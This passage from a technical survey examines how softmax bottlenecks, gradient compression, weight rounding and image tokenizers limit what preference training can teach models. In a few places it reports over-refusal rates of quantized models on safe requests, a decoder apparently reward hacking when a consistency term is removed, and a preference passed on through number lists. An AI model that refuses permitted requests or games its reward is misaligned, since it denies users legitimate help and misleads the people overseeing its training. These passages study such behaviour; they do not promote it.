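The bottleneck therefore matters for preferences about how often a model gives each answer, and hardly at all for preferences about which answer is best. It can also prevent a model from reaching the exact optimum of RLHF, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model makes the ideal policy π* spread probability across answers. A policy π then loses β · KL(π ‖ π*) in value. If π* chooses Ann or Cat with equal probability, a policy that always chooses Ann loses β · log 2, or about 0.07 points of reward when β is 0.1. This figure greatly understates the loss to a user who wanted a fair draw, since the reward doesn't measure fairness. But a model that can write more than one token can avoid the problem by first writing "heads" or "tails" at random, if it can balance that pair, and then naming Ann or Cat accordingly.

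Work from 2026 mostly suggests that the limit does little harm in real models. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) report that even random token vectors can produce accurate probabilities for rather large numbers of the top tokens at the same time. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) nevertheless describes the softmax bottleneck as a partial obstacle in practice.

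*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) measures the effect of the bottleneck more directly. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia language models and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then discarded the rest of the network to isolate the bottleneck, and fitted a free vector of 2,560 numbers to each context and each token, the same width as in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. These vectors fit the true frequencies far better than any trained Pythia model did, including one with 12 billion parameters, so most of the models' error must have a cause other than the bottleneck. However, the comparison favors the free vectors, because 84,000 contexts are much easier to fit than the roughly 300 billion predictions the Pythia models made during training.

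Trained models may produce a narrower range of outputs than their output layer allows. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built similar tables for longer continuations instead of single tokens, and found that tables of low rank approximated them well. This pattern doesn't follow from the softmax bottleneck and is absent at the start of training, so the models apparently learn it. The bottleneck itself is a representation limit, because no amount of feedback can remove it from a model of fixed width.

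### Feedback lost at the output layer

During training, the gradient passes backward through the output layer. For each context, it starts as V numbers, each of which is the model's probability for one token minus that token's observed frequency. The output layer multiplies these numbers by the token vectors and passes only D numbers to the layers below.

In the model with four names, a gradient (g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄) becomes (g₁ − g₃, g₂ − g₄). A correction that would raise Ann and Cat equally and lower Ben and Dan equally becomes (0, 0). The token vectors can still change, but the rest of the network receives no signal.

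Godey and Artzi measured this loss in five families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that the part of the gradient removed by the output layer has 95 to 99 per cent of the original gradient's length. The surviving part still has 14 to 31 per cent of that length, because the two parts are at right angles and their squared lengths add up to the square of the original. For example, if the lost part has 95 per cent of the original length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31 per cent. In Llama-3.1-70B, the surviving gradient still pushed the observed token in the right direction, but it contained more noise about unlikely tokens.

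To find out whether the loss slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about two billion parameters each on 11 billion tokens of text. They used the same network below the output layer in every model and limited that layer's rank to values from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest rank needed only 700 million tokens to match the final loss of the model with the lowest, a sixteenfold difference. But lowering the rank also restricts which probabilities a model can express, so the experiment doesn't separate a learning limit from a representation limit.

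Their other experiment separates the two. They invented a language in which every sequence repeats a single token, so a model only has to copy the previous token. A model with D ≥ 2 can express this rule almost perfectly for any vocabulary. A real model with D = 576 learned it when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 tokens it failed at every learning rate they tried. Since the model could express the rule, the failure was in learning it. The cause is less certain, because every model trained on 41 million tokens, so each token appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and only about 300 times in the largest. Rare tokens would be harder to learn even without a narrow output layer.

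Preference training passes its gradients through the same layer, so they should be compressed in the same way, although these experiments covered only ordinary training on text. More expressive output layers don't remove the compression, because the gradient still has to fit into D numbers. Godey and Artzi also tried three direct remedies, including a penalty for updates that differed from the full gradient, and all of them slowed training.

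### When the rejected answer resembles the preferred one

DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred answer and a rejected one, but both can fall as the gap grows. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls from −10 to −15 and the rejected answer's falls from −12 to −20, the gap grows from 2 to 5, yet the preferred answer becomes about 150 times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this "likelihood displacement" and traced it to the model's internal representations.

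Suppose people prefer "No" to "Never". Training moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference between the two token vectors. The table gives invented vectors for three answers. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), and the last column shows how a unit step in that direction changes each score.

| Answer | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 |
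| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

The probability of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the preference requires, but the probability of "Yes" rises relative to both. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so their difference contains little of the negative meaning they share.

Real models behave this way too. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

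For longer answers, they derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The researchers selected sets of 512 pairs with different scores from UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data, and trained a model on each set. Training made the preferred answers more likely in the sets with low scores and less likely in the sets with high scores, with larger drops at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which measures how different their wording is, didn't predict the effect.

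Their main experiment trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and refusals counted as better than compliance. Both models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70 per cent of requests both answers were refusals and a reward model chose between them. DPO made the models refuse less often. The refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, because lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of refusals in general.

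Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Displacement is therefore a limit on learning, since the same models could learn to refuse more often once the data changed. The granularity of the hidden states still contributes to displacement, even though no two answers have to share a state.

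Later studies support the explanation and look for other remedies. In a small experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one, but hardly affected unrelated answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO, and argues that similar pairs may contain useful information that the loss in these methods can't use. Discarding similar pairs, as Razin and colleagues did, could therefore remove the comparisons that teach fine distinctions.

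### Changes too small to store

Storing a model's weights in few bits restricts which policies the model can hold, although weights are not a representation of an input or an output. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has a gap of about 0.00012 between neighbouring values near 0.02. If a weight starts on one of these values, rounding to the nearest one removes any change smaller than half the gap, or 0.00006. Reinforcement learning often changes a weight by only about 0.000001 per step, so the stored weight may need some 60 steps in the same direction before it changes.

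*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that changes too small to alter a BF16 weight are permanently lost if the BF16 weights are the only copy. Usually the training program also keeps a 32-bit master copy, where small changes accumulate until they cross a rounding boundary and alter the BF16 weight.

Even if rounding only delays updates, the delay can reduce accuracy. Gao and Gao (2026) found in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that each training step changed only 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of the BF16 weights in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The copy that generated answers lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy. In one test on logic puzzles, a single step raised the accuracy of a model running in 32 bits from 17 to 84 per cent, while a rounded copy stayed at 19 per cent for three steps.

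Their remedy is to round weights at random. A weight three-tenths of the way from one stored value to the next rounds up 30 per cent of the time, so its average stays correct. They also compute the training loss on the rounded copy, and the remedy failed when they did not. It did better in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs, about equally well in six and worse in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) likewise found that random rounding removed a slowdown in BF16 training. Since the number format stayed the same, the slowdown was a learning limit. These experiments used tasks with checkable answers, but preference training with equally small steps would face the same rounding problem.

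### Rounding after training

Developers often compress a finished model further, to eight or four bits per weight, which can undo some of what it has learned. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a weight that moves from 5.0 to 5.3 in training and returns to 5 when rounded to a whole number. They trained DeepSeek-V3 to adopt a conversational style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. Standard rounding to eight bits lowered the score to 1.081, while general ability held steady.

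They then chose the scale of the rounding grid so that as many weights as possible kept the direction of their change. This raised the style score to 1.718 with the same number of bits. When they instead chose the scale to minimise ordinary rounding error, the score fell as low as 0.260, almost back to that of the untrained model. As with InsightTok's codes, the result depended more on what the rounding preserved than on the number of bits. However, DeepSeek had released the original weights in eight bits, so many of them probably started on or near a value on the rounding grid, which would make it unusually easy for rounding to return this model's weights to where they started.

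Small changes survive rounding better when weights start at arbitrary points between stored values. Suppose stored values are one unit apart and training adds 0.1 to every weight. About one weight in ten crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by a whole unit, so the average change is still 0.1, though with rounding errors about three times that size.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested how this affects a preference. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to name the panda as their favourite animal, some on text that mentioned pandas and others on lists of numbers written by a copy instructed to love pandas. Such lists can transmit a preference without mentioning it. The table shows the percentage probability of answering "panda" for two training runs of each kind. HQQ and NF4 are rounding methods with errors of almost the same size.

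| Training data | 16 bits | 4 bits, HQQ | 4 bits, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral number lists (average) | 17.3 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Panda lover's number lists | 53.1, 55.8 | 60.9, 66.9 | 27.9, 29.5 |
| Text mentioning pandas | 50.8, 51.2 | 50.0, 51.6 | 53.0, 51.3 |

In the models trained on the panda lover's numbers, both methods preserved more than 99 per cent of the weight change along its original direction, yet one strengthened the preference and the other removed most of it. Shuffling HQQ's rounding errors among nearby weights changed the preference's strength to between 0.22 and 1.58 times its original value. The preference learned from explicit text barely changed under either method. However, the models trained on explicit text had trained for only nine steps, compared with 342 for the others, so the difference may come from the size of the weight changes rather than the kind of data.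 The experiment covers only one model and one harmless preference.

Studies of safety training find similarly mixed effects. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, reports that one small model complied with 45.0 per cent of manipulative requests before four-bit rounding and 34.8 per cent afterwards. In a different test, another model's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent. If rounding simply erased safety training, both models should have become less safe. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models wrongly refused an average of 18.6 per cent of safe requests at 16 bits and 19.1 per cent at four, although the rate rose by 22.4 points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another.

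Rounding can also affect the reward model that supplies the feedback. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, rounded eight reward models to four bits and found that between 1.1 and 12.3 per cent of their verdicts on pairs of answers changed. In one model, 60 verdicts became wrong and 59 became right, so its accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points. The changes were concentrated in close comparisons, and roughly followed

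chance of a changed verdict = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where m is the original gap between the two scores, σ is the typical error that rounding adds to it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap as large as σ has about a 16 per cent chance of reversing, and a gap twice as large about 2 per cent. GRPO's rescaling of scores could make such errors worse.

These effects are also mostly learning limits, because better rounding can often recover the behaviour in the same number of bits. Some number of bits must be too small to hold a given preference, but a failed compression doesn't show what that number is. Masud and Shefa's models stopped producing valid answers at two bits. That result rules out only one way of rounding an existing model, and a model trained from the start with two-bit weights might still learn to prefer pandas.

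## Whether feedback can repair a lossy tokenizer

If rounding a model's weights spoils a preference, the developer can go back to the unrounded weights and round them differently. A tokenizer is harder to replace, because the policy would have to learn new codes. In preference training, developers therefore usually keep the tokenizer fixed and train only the policy. This can make the best available outputs more common, but it can't expand the set of outputs the tokenizer can represent.

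The table lists what a developer could change, in order of how much each change can restore.

| What changes | Outputs the system can produce | Images that shared a code |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | Same as before | Still share it |
| Decoder | New ones in place of old ones | Still share it |
| Extra information beside the code | New ones as well as old ones | Separated if the extra information differs |
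| Encoder and codebook | A different set, no larger unless the code has more bits | Some separated, others perhaps merged |
| Continuous output | Far more | Mostly separated, unless the encoder drops the difference |

### Training the policy alone

Image generators usually learn to predict tokens, and two sets of predictions with the same number of mistakes can decode to pictures of very different quality. He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *reAR* by swapping a policy's wrong tokens for other wrong tokens whose codebook vectors were closer to the right ones. The pictures came closer to the originals even though the number of mistakes stayed the same. Mistakes scattered through the sequence also did more damage than mistakes confined to its end, because the policy bases each token on the ones before it.

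Their remedy changes the policy's original training and leaves the tokenizer unchanged. It replaces some preceding tokens with random ones so that the policy learns to recover from mistakes. It also trains the policy's internal states to predict the codebook vectors of the current and next tokens, since index numbers alone don't show which entries are similar. With 461 million parameters, the generator reached an FID of 1.86, compared with 3.02 after ordinary training (lower is better). Encoding and decoding real images with the same tokenizer gives an FID of 1.97. The 1.86 and 1.97 figures may not use the same reference images, but they suggest that the policy had become a minor source of error by this measure.

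Liao, He and colleagues (2025), in *VA-π*, applied reinforcement learning to a finished policy. They encode a real image, have the policy predict each token from the true tokens before it, and sample eight versions of the whole grid. The decoder turns each version into pixels, and the reward measures how close it is to the original:

reward = −(squared pixel error + w · perceptual error)

where w is a fixed weight. GRPO then makes the closest versions more likely. A further loss term keeps the policy predicting the real image's tokens, and without it the FID rose to 38.63.

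The table compares this method with other ways of matching the policy and decoder of LlamaGen-XXL, a generator with 1.4 billion parameters.

| What training changed | FID without guidance | FID with guidance | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.36 | 2.37 | – |
| Decoder, 100 steps | 14.26 | 2.72 | 18 |
| Decoder, 10,000 steps | 22.99 | 4.31 | 207 |
| Policy, straight-through gradient | 11.46 | 4.17 | 381 |
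| Policy, VA-π | 7.65 | 2.28 | 25 |

VA-π halved the FID without guidance but barely changed it with guidance. For a smaller LlamaGen with guidance, VA-π made the FID slightly worse, raising it from 2.79 to 2.94. Guidance may already steer the policy away from many of the codes that VA-π teaches it to avoid.

Although the reward involves no human judgements, the method also improved scores on HPSv2, a network trained on people's choices between images. The smaller LlamaGen's score rose from 0.153 to 0.211, slightly above the 0.208 of a version trained with GRPO on external reward models. Because the tokenizer was the same throughout, its codes could already represent the higher-scoring images. That part of the original shortfall therefore came from what the model had learned, not from the tokenizer.

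### Where the gradient stops

Reinforcement learning gives the policy one score for each picture. The gradient of that score is more informative because it shows how changing each pixel would affect the score. This gradient can be backpropagated through the decoder, but not through the discrete choice of code.

Suppose the policy gives codebook entry 17 a probability of 0.60 and entry 42 a probability of 0.40, and samples entry 17. Raising the first probability to 0.61 almost always leaves the sample unchanged, and therefore the picture and its score. Occasionally the sample switches and the picture changes abruptly. Neither case provides a gradient for training the policy.

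The straight-through estimator supplies an artificial gradient. According to the supplement to *VA-π*, the simplest version worsened LlamaGen-XXL's FID from 14.36 to 36.70. Adding random noise to the policy's scores before choosing each token lowered FID to 11.46, the figure in the table, but that training took 15 times as long as VA-π. GRPO avoids the problem because it needs only the score of each finished picture to raise the probability of the codes that did well.

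### When the policy drifts from its decoder

Jian, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RankE* that training only the policy can raise the scores while the pictures get worse. The decoder learned to draw pictures from the codes of real images, but rewards push the policy towards other codes, which the decoder may draw badly. They call this "latent covariate shift".

To measure it, they counted how often each codebook entry occurred in 5,000 generated images and in 5,000 real photographs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies rose by 24 per cent during ordinary GRPO training, and the policy concentrated on fewer entries. These counts don't reflect how the tokens are arranged, so they could miss unusual combinations of common entries, which might be just as hard to decode.

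RankE trains the policy and the decoder in turn. In the first stage, the decoder stays fixed while the policy generates eight images for each prompt and learns from their scores through GRPO. In the second stage, the policy stays fixed while the decoder learns to draw the codes that the policy now produces. No gradient has to pass through the choice of code, because each part learns from a signal that can reach it. The decoder's loss is

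loss = reconstruction + 0.5 · adversarial + consistency − 0.1 · reward

The reconstruction term measures how well the decoder still reproduces real images from their codes. The adversarial term measures how real the generated images look, giving more weight to those with high rewards. The consistency term penalises differences between the decoder's images and those of a second, slowly changing decoder, whose weights are an average of the first decoder's recent weights. The last term sends the reward's gradient directly into the decoder, which is possible when the reward comes from a network like CLIP.

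Jian and colleagues judged the results mainly by two measures. The CLIP score turns a picture and its caption into lists of numbers and multiplies their cosine similarity by 100, so a higher score means a closer match. FID compares whole collections of images through the features of an image-recognition network. With a single feature, it would be

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the feature's averages in the real and generated images, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. If the averages are 5 and 6 and the standard deviations 2 and 1, the FID is 2. The full measure uses many features and also compares how they vary together. A model that produced one excellent picture over and over would get a poor FID, because its images wouldn't vary.

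The main experiment used LlamaGen-XL, which has 775 million parameters, and a CLIP reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 15,000 captioned images, then compared ways to continue training. GenEval, in the last column, automatically checks whether pictures contain the objects, numbers and colours requested in the prompt.

| Model | CLIP score | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.54 | 15.24 | 0.309 |
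| After fine-tuning | 31.86 | 16.58 | 0.374 |
| Then policy only | 32.45 | 17.76 | 0.417 |
| Then decoder only | 33.41 | 18.68 | 0.403 |
| Then both (RankE) | 33.76 | 15.21 | 0.425 |

Training the policy alone improved the match with the caption but worsened the FID, as the drift argument predicts. Training both parts gave the best result on every measure, but the FID of 15.21 is essentially the same as the original model's 15.24. RankE recovered the realism lost during fine-tuning and improved the other measures.

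### What the decoder contributed

The most surprising result is that training the decoder alone raised the CLIP score more than twice as much as training the policy did, without changing which codes the policy chose. The decoder doesn't receive the caption, so it can't add a dog the caption mentions unless the codes already indicate one. It may have learned to draw objects more clearly, or to add patterns that raise the CLIP score of almost any picture.

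There is evidence for both explanations. The GenEval score also rose, from 0.374 to 0.403, so some objects may have become easier to recognise. GenEval finds objects with a separate detector and uses a CLIP model only to judge their colours. But CLIP supplied both the reward and the CLIP score, and the FID got worse. When Jian and colleagues removed the direct CLIP gradient from the full method, the CLIP score fell to 32.53, barely above the 32.45 from policy-only training. Removing the adversarial term lowered it to 32.12, so the gradient wasn't sufficient by itself either.

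Giving extra weight to high-reward images mattered less. When all images had equal weight in the adversarial term, the CLIP score was 33.43 and the FID was 15.65. Removing the consistency term raised the CLIP score to 34.17 but worsened the FID to 19.03, which looks like reward hacking by the decoder.

RankE also kept the policy's code frequencies close to their starting values. This doesn't quite fit the idea of a decoder adapting to a drifting policy, because the drift would then continue and only do less harm. A new decoder can reduce the drift itself only by changing which codes earn high rewards. Perhaps the policy could gain less reward from unusual codes once the decoder was supplying part of the reward.

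It is unclear how reliable the improvement in FID is. In a separate test of the weight on the consistency term, the paper reports a CLIP score of 34.13 and an FID of 18.78 for the default setting. That FID is worse than the one for policy-only training, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Results with other models and rewards were more modest. On the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, adding decoder training to GRPO raised the CLIP score from 33.60 to 33.86 and GenEval from 0.746 to 0.750, and lowered the FID from 25.59 to 25.19. The original Janus-Pro had an FID of 18.95, and most of the increase from that level came from the initial fine-tuning. Jian and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their images and Janus-Pro's undisclosed training data. When they trained LlamaGen-XL on HPSv2 instead of CLIP, adding decoder training raised the HPSv2 score by 0.002 to 0.004 on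 each of three kinds of image. The reported overall average rose by 0.008, but that average is higher than any of the three scores it appears to summarise.

RankE takes about 20 hours on eight GPUs instead of 19, but its peak memory use rises from 33 to 56 gigabytes. The researchers also list the frozen encoder as a limitation. They kept it frozen so that the codes of real images would stay a stable target for the reconstruction term.

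### A new decoder adds no codes

LlamaGen-XL represents an image as 256 tokens from a codebook of 16,384 entries, which allows 2^3,584 token sequences. Training the decoder changes which image each sequence produces, but not the number of sequences. A deterministic decoder produces one image per sequence, so if every sequence already produces a different image, training can add a new image only by replacing an old one.

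Suppose a tokenizer has only two codes for the lettering on a poster, and customers want four different words. No decoder can draw more than two of them. If the old decoder drew both codes as grey smudges, a new one could draw "OPEN" and "SALE" clearly without losing anything customers wanted. If the old decoder already drew those two words, a new one could add "EXIT" only by dropping one of them.

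Decoder training can therefore reduce the representation limit considerably when the codes it reassigns are of little use. Such codes probably exist, since Kubaty and colleagues found that very different codes can decode to almost the same picture. Training would still have to find them and teach the policy to use them. RankE allows this in principle, but its reconstruction term trains the decoder to keep its old behaviour on the codes of real images.

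A new decoder also can't fix collisions in the encoder. If images of two medicine packets have the same code, the decoder can draw a legible dose, but it can't recover which dose was on the original packet. In InsightTok, retraining only a decoder to preserve text raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. A developer can sometimes separate two such images without changing the tokenizer by searching for codes that decode to something closer to each original, as Kubaty and colleagues did. This works only if the decoder can already draw the difference between the images.

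Whether decoder training helps also depends on its target. In their decoder-only tests, Liao and colleagues trained the decoder to reproduce a real image from the policy's imperfect predictions of that image's tokens. Several images can be consistent with the same wrong tokens, so the decoder's best output is a blurred compromise, and more training made the FID much worse. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) reduces this problem by keeping some of the real image's tokens, which makes the original a more reasonable target.

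Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, drop the individual targets. They freeze the policy, decode the codes it generates, and train the decoder so that the pictures, as a group, match the statistics of real ones. One pass of training lowered FID in all 11 models they tested, including from 4.23 to 1.87 in LlamaGen-L. The codes did not change, so much of the original error came from how the decoder turned them into pictures.

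Part of that gain may be specific to FID, because it was one of the quantities the training minimised. LlamaGen-L also improved on the features of three networks that the training hadn't used, but at least five of the other models got worse on one of the three. Statistics for a whole collection of images also can't show whether a particular person got the picture they wanted.

*Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers* (2025) trained a tokenizer to recover images from partly hidden or noisy representations. Retraining the decoder on clean representations improved generated pictures but made it worse at recovering images from damaged ones. Few users would mind that loss, but it shows that improving a decoder on some inputs can make it worse on others.

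### Adding information beside the code

If the codes are too few or record the wrong things, the system can carry the missing detail separately. *DecQ* (2026) does this for a tokenizer built on a frozen vision network, whose features describe objects well but lack fine detail. It adds a few extra tokens that collect detail from the network's intermediate layers. The generator produces both kinds of token together, and the decoder combines them. DecQ's representations are continuous, but the same approach could supplement a codebook. Gryphon's track scorer, which distinguishes songs that share a code, is a similar addition to a recommender.

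Because the generator chooses the extra tokens, feedback on finished pictures could in principle train that choice too. This is not true of every added component. *LongCat-Next* (2026) freezes its encoder and codebook, decodes the codes into an image, and then refines the image with a second network. This refiner starts from noise and receives only the codes and the first image. It can add believable texture, but it gets no further instructions about which texture a user wants. Feedback could train it to produce sharper lettering in general, but if the codes don't record which word belongs on a sign, the refiner still has to guess the word.

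### Letting training reach the encoder and codebook

Only a new encoder can record differences that the old one discarded. Training the encoder together with the generator might produce one, but it can also lead the encoder to discard more, because codes that contain less information are easier for the generator to predict. If every image had the same code, the generator would predict it perfectly, but every picture it produced would be identical.

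Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a milder form of this failure in *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer*. They let the generator's prediction loss change the tokenizer, then added a second loss that compares the image decoded from the generator's predictions with the original.

| Training | Tokens predicted correctly (%) | Codebook in use (%) | FID, reconstructed | FID, generated |
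|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer trained separately | 11.8 | 99.8 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| Joint training, prediction loss | 30.2 | 51.8 | 4.92 | 8.01 |
| Joint training, both losses | 11.9 | 99.7 | 1.02 | 3.32 |

With the prediction loss alone, the tokens became much easier to predict because the tokenizer had stopped using half of its codebook. Adding a comparison in pixels removed this incentive, and the generated images were slightly better than with separate training. Preference training would need a similar safeguard. If the reward model didn't penalize the loss of variety or detail in the pictures, training could lead the encoder to discard both.

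Continuous representations have the same weakness. *SpeeDiff* (2026) reports that sending a diffusion model's loss into the encoder collapses the representation, and the model can then do well by predicting nearly constant values. REPA-E (Leng, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this while still training a diffusion model and its autoencoder together. It stops the diffusion loss from reaching the encoder but lets through another loss, which rewards the diffusion model's internal features for resembling those of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. *GuaVAE* (2026) also blocks the diffusion loss, but takes its guidance from a second diffusion model.

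The gains from REPA-E were large. *GEAR* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an FID of 1.69 without guidance for a diffusion model trained with REPA-E, compared with 5.90 for one of the same size with similar feature matching but a fixed autoencoder. Jian and colleagues cite REPA-E as a precedent for training the decoder, but REPA-E's distinctive loss works by changing the encoder, which RankE leaves frozen.

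REPA-E's gains may not come from training the autoencoder and diffusion model together. In *RoAR-VAE*, Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed the diffusion model from this training and kept only the task of predicting DINOv2's features from a noisy version of the representation. They then trained new image generators on each autoencoder. After 32,000 steps, the generator scored 60.9 out of 100 on GenEval with the simplified method's autoencoder, 60.6 with REPA-E's and 47.6 with one trained only to reconstruct images. The benefit came from the extra loss on the encoder, which required no feedback from a generator.

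GEAR adapts the idea to codebooks, where choosing the nearest vector blocks the gradient. In the main training path, the generator learns from discrete tokens. A parallel path replaces each token with a mixture of codebook entries, giving the closest entries the most weight. The mixture changes smoothly with the encoder's output, so it can carry a gradient from the DINOv2 comparison back to the encoder and codebook. With a straight-through gradient instead, the codebook collapsed and the FID was about 105.

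Lin and colleagues then froze the improved tokenizer and trained new generators on it. A generator with 343 million parameters reached an FID of 8.66 without guidance and 2.95 with it, compared with 12.70 and 3.15 on the old tokenizer. In a separate text-prompt test, the GenEval score rose from 0.272 to 0.334. These gains came mainly from tokens that were easier to predict, while reconstruction quality stayed about the same. GEAR therefore reduced the learning limit more than the representation limit.

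None of these methods trained the encoder or codebook on human judgements. Restoring a particular detail would require a loss that rewards it, as InsightTok's does for text and faces. Human feedback could help developers choose which details to reward. If raters keep rejecting pictures with smudged lettering, developers learn that the next tokenizer should preserve lettering better, even though the ratings never enter its loss.

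### Continuous outputs

Replacing the codebook with continuous numbers removes the nearest-vector step, which lets a reward's gradient pass from the picture back to the generator. The encoder still compresses the image, though. FLUX's continuous autoencoder, for example, lost much of the small text in TokBench. RoAR-VAE raised accuracy on small text by 17 percentage points over FLUX, partly by training the encoder so that the whole image could be recovered from a noisy version of its representation. It also stores 32 numbers at each position, twice as many as FLUX, which may explain some of the gain.

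Feedback can still miss details in a continuous system. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) notes that most reward models score pixels, while the generator works on an autoencoder's compressed representation, and that this mismatch makes training slower and more complicated. It proposes a reward model that reads the compressed representation directly. Such a model can't respond to anything the autoencoder has dropped, just as speech rewards computed from tokens can't respond to qualities the tokens omit.

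A finer discrete code may offer fidelity similar to that of a continuous representation. *Generative Refinement Networks for Visual Synthesis* (2026) describes a discrete tokenizer that quantizes in several rounds and matches the fidelity of its continuous counterpart at a higher compression rate. Its reconstructions are comparable to those of Wan 2.1, a leading continuous tokenizer for video, with a quarter of the data. A developer who needs more detail may therefore be able to keep discrete codes, but the policy would have to learn the new codes before preference training could resume.

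## How to test for the limit, and what it means for alignment

Before replacing a tokenizer and retraining the policy, a developer needs to know whether the tokenizer is the problem. Reconstruction scores don't measure preference, so a more direct test is to check whether people still prefer the same samples after the tokenizer has encoded and decoded them.

### The round-trip preference test

The test starts with pairs of recordings or images for which a panel has already established people's preferences. The developer encodes and decodes both items in each pair and asks new raters to choose between the results. Other new raters judge the original pairs, to show how often people agree with the panel when encoding hasn't removed any information. Finally, a reward model given only the codes predicts the panel's preferences.

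In an invented example, new raters agree with the panel on 90 per cent of the original pairs and 78 per cent of the pairs after the round trip. The reward model agrees on 70 per cent. The shortfall then splits into

90 − 78 = 12 points lost in the tokenizer

78 − 70 = 8 points lost in learning

More feedback or a better reward model could recover the eight points, but probably not the twelve. Twelve points is also a bigger loss than it sounds, because raters who can't tell two outputs apart still guess right half the time. If the round trip makes a share f of the pairs indistinguishable and leaves the rest unaffected, then

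0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.5 × f = 0.78

which gives f = 0.3. People can no longer express their preference on three pairs in ten.

This split assumes that the decoder reveals everything the codes contain. If it doesn't, the decoder accounts for some of the twelve points, and a reward model might outperform the raters by using information in the codes that they can't hear or see. Training a large classifier on the codes would test this, since a score above 78 per cent would suggest that the codes contain more than the decoder reveals. The eight points may also understate the learning limit. Individual raters make mistakes, which a reward model trained on many verdicts can average out, so the best possible score could be above 78 per cent even with a perfect decoder.

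The choice of pairs can mislead even more. If both outputs came from the model's own decoder, they already lack whatever it can't produce, and a second round trip will change little. The test would then show almost no limit, even if the real one was severe. The pairs should therefore include real recordings or photographs, or outputs from a more detailed system.

A decoder can also hide lost detail by replacing it with something sharp but wrong, such as an incorrect dose on a medicine packet. Raters who don't know the right dose will accept it, so they need to see the original request or image alongside each pair.

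Some speech tokenizers have no decoder of their own. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) left one, S3Tokenizer, out of its round trips for this reason. A developer has to test such a tokenizer with the decoder that the finished system will use, including any inputs the decoder gets from outside the tokenizer.

The number of pairs matters too. With 500 pairs and one new verdict per pair in each condition, the margin of error is about 4.5 points on the tokenizer's share and 5.4 on the share lost in learning, so the example would show fairly clearly that both losses exist, but not which is larger.

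### Searching for the best reachable output

The round trip tests only the codes that the encoder produces. A policy can produce any code, including some that decode to something better, so a poor round trip doesn't prove that a good output is unreachable.

Kubaty and colleagues measured how much accuracy an image tokenizer can lose through its encoder's choice of codes. They left 12 tokenizers unchanged and searched for codes that reproduced each image more accurately. PSNR rose by 0.9 to 1.9 decibels, which cuts squared pixel error by about 19 to 35 per cent. At least 99.7 per cent of images improved. With LlamaGen's tokenizer, the search replaced 64 per cent of the tokens.

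Pixel accuracy is the wrong target for a preference test, though. The search tended to smooth feathers and other fine textures, and by one measure a typical image kept only 54 per cent of the original's finest detail. Adding a term to the search raised this to 74 per cent and kept most of the gain in PSNR. To find the output people like best, the search should maximise a score based on their preferences, and raters should then judge the results.

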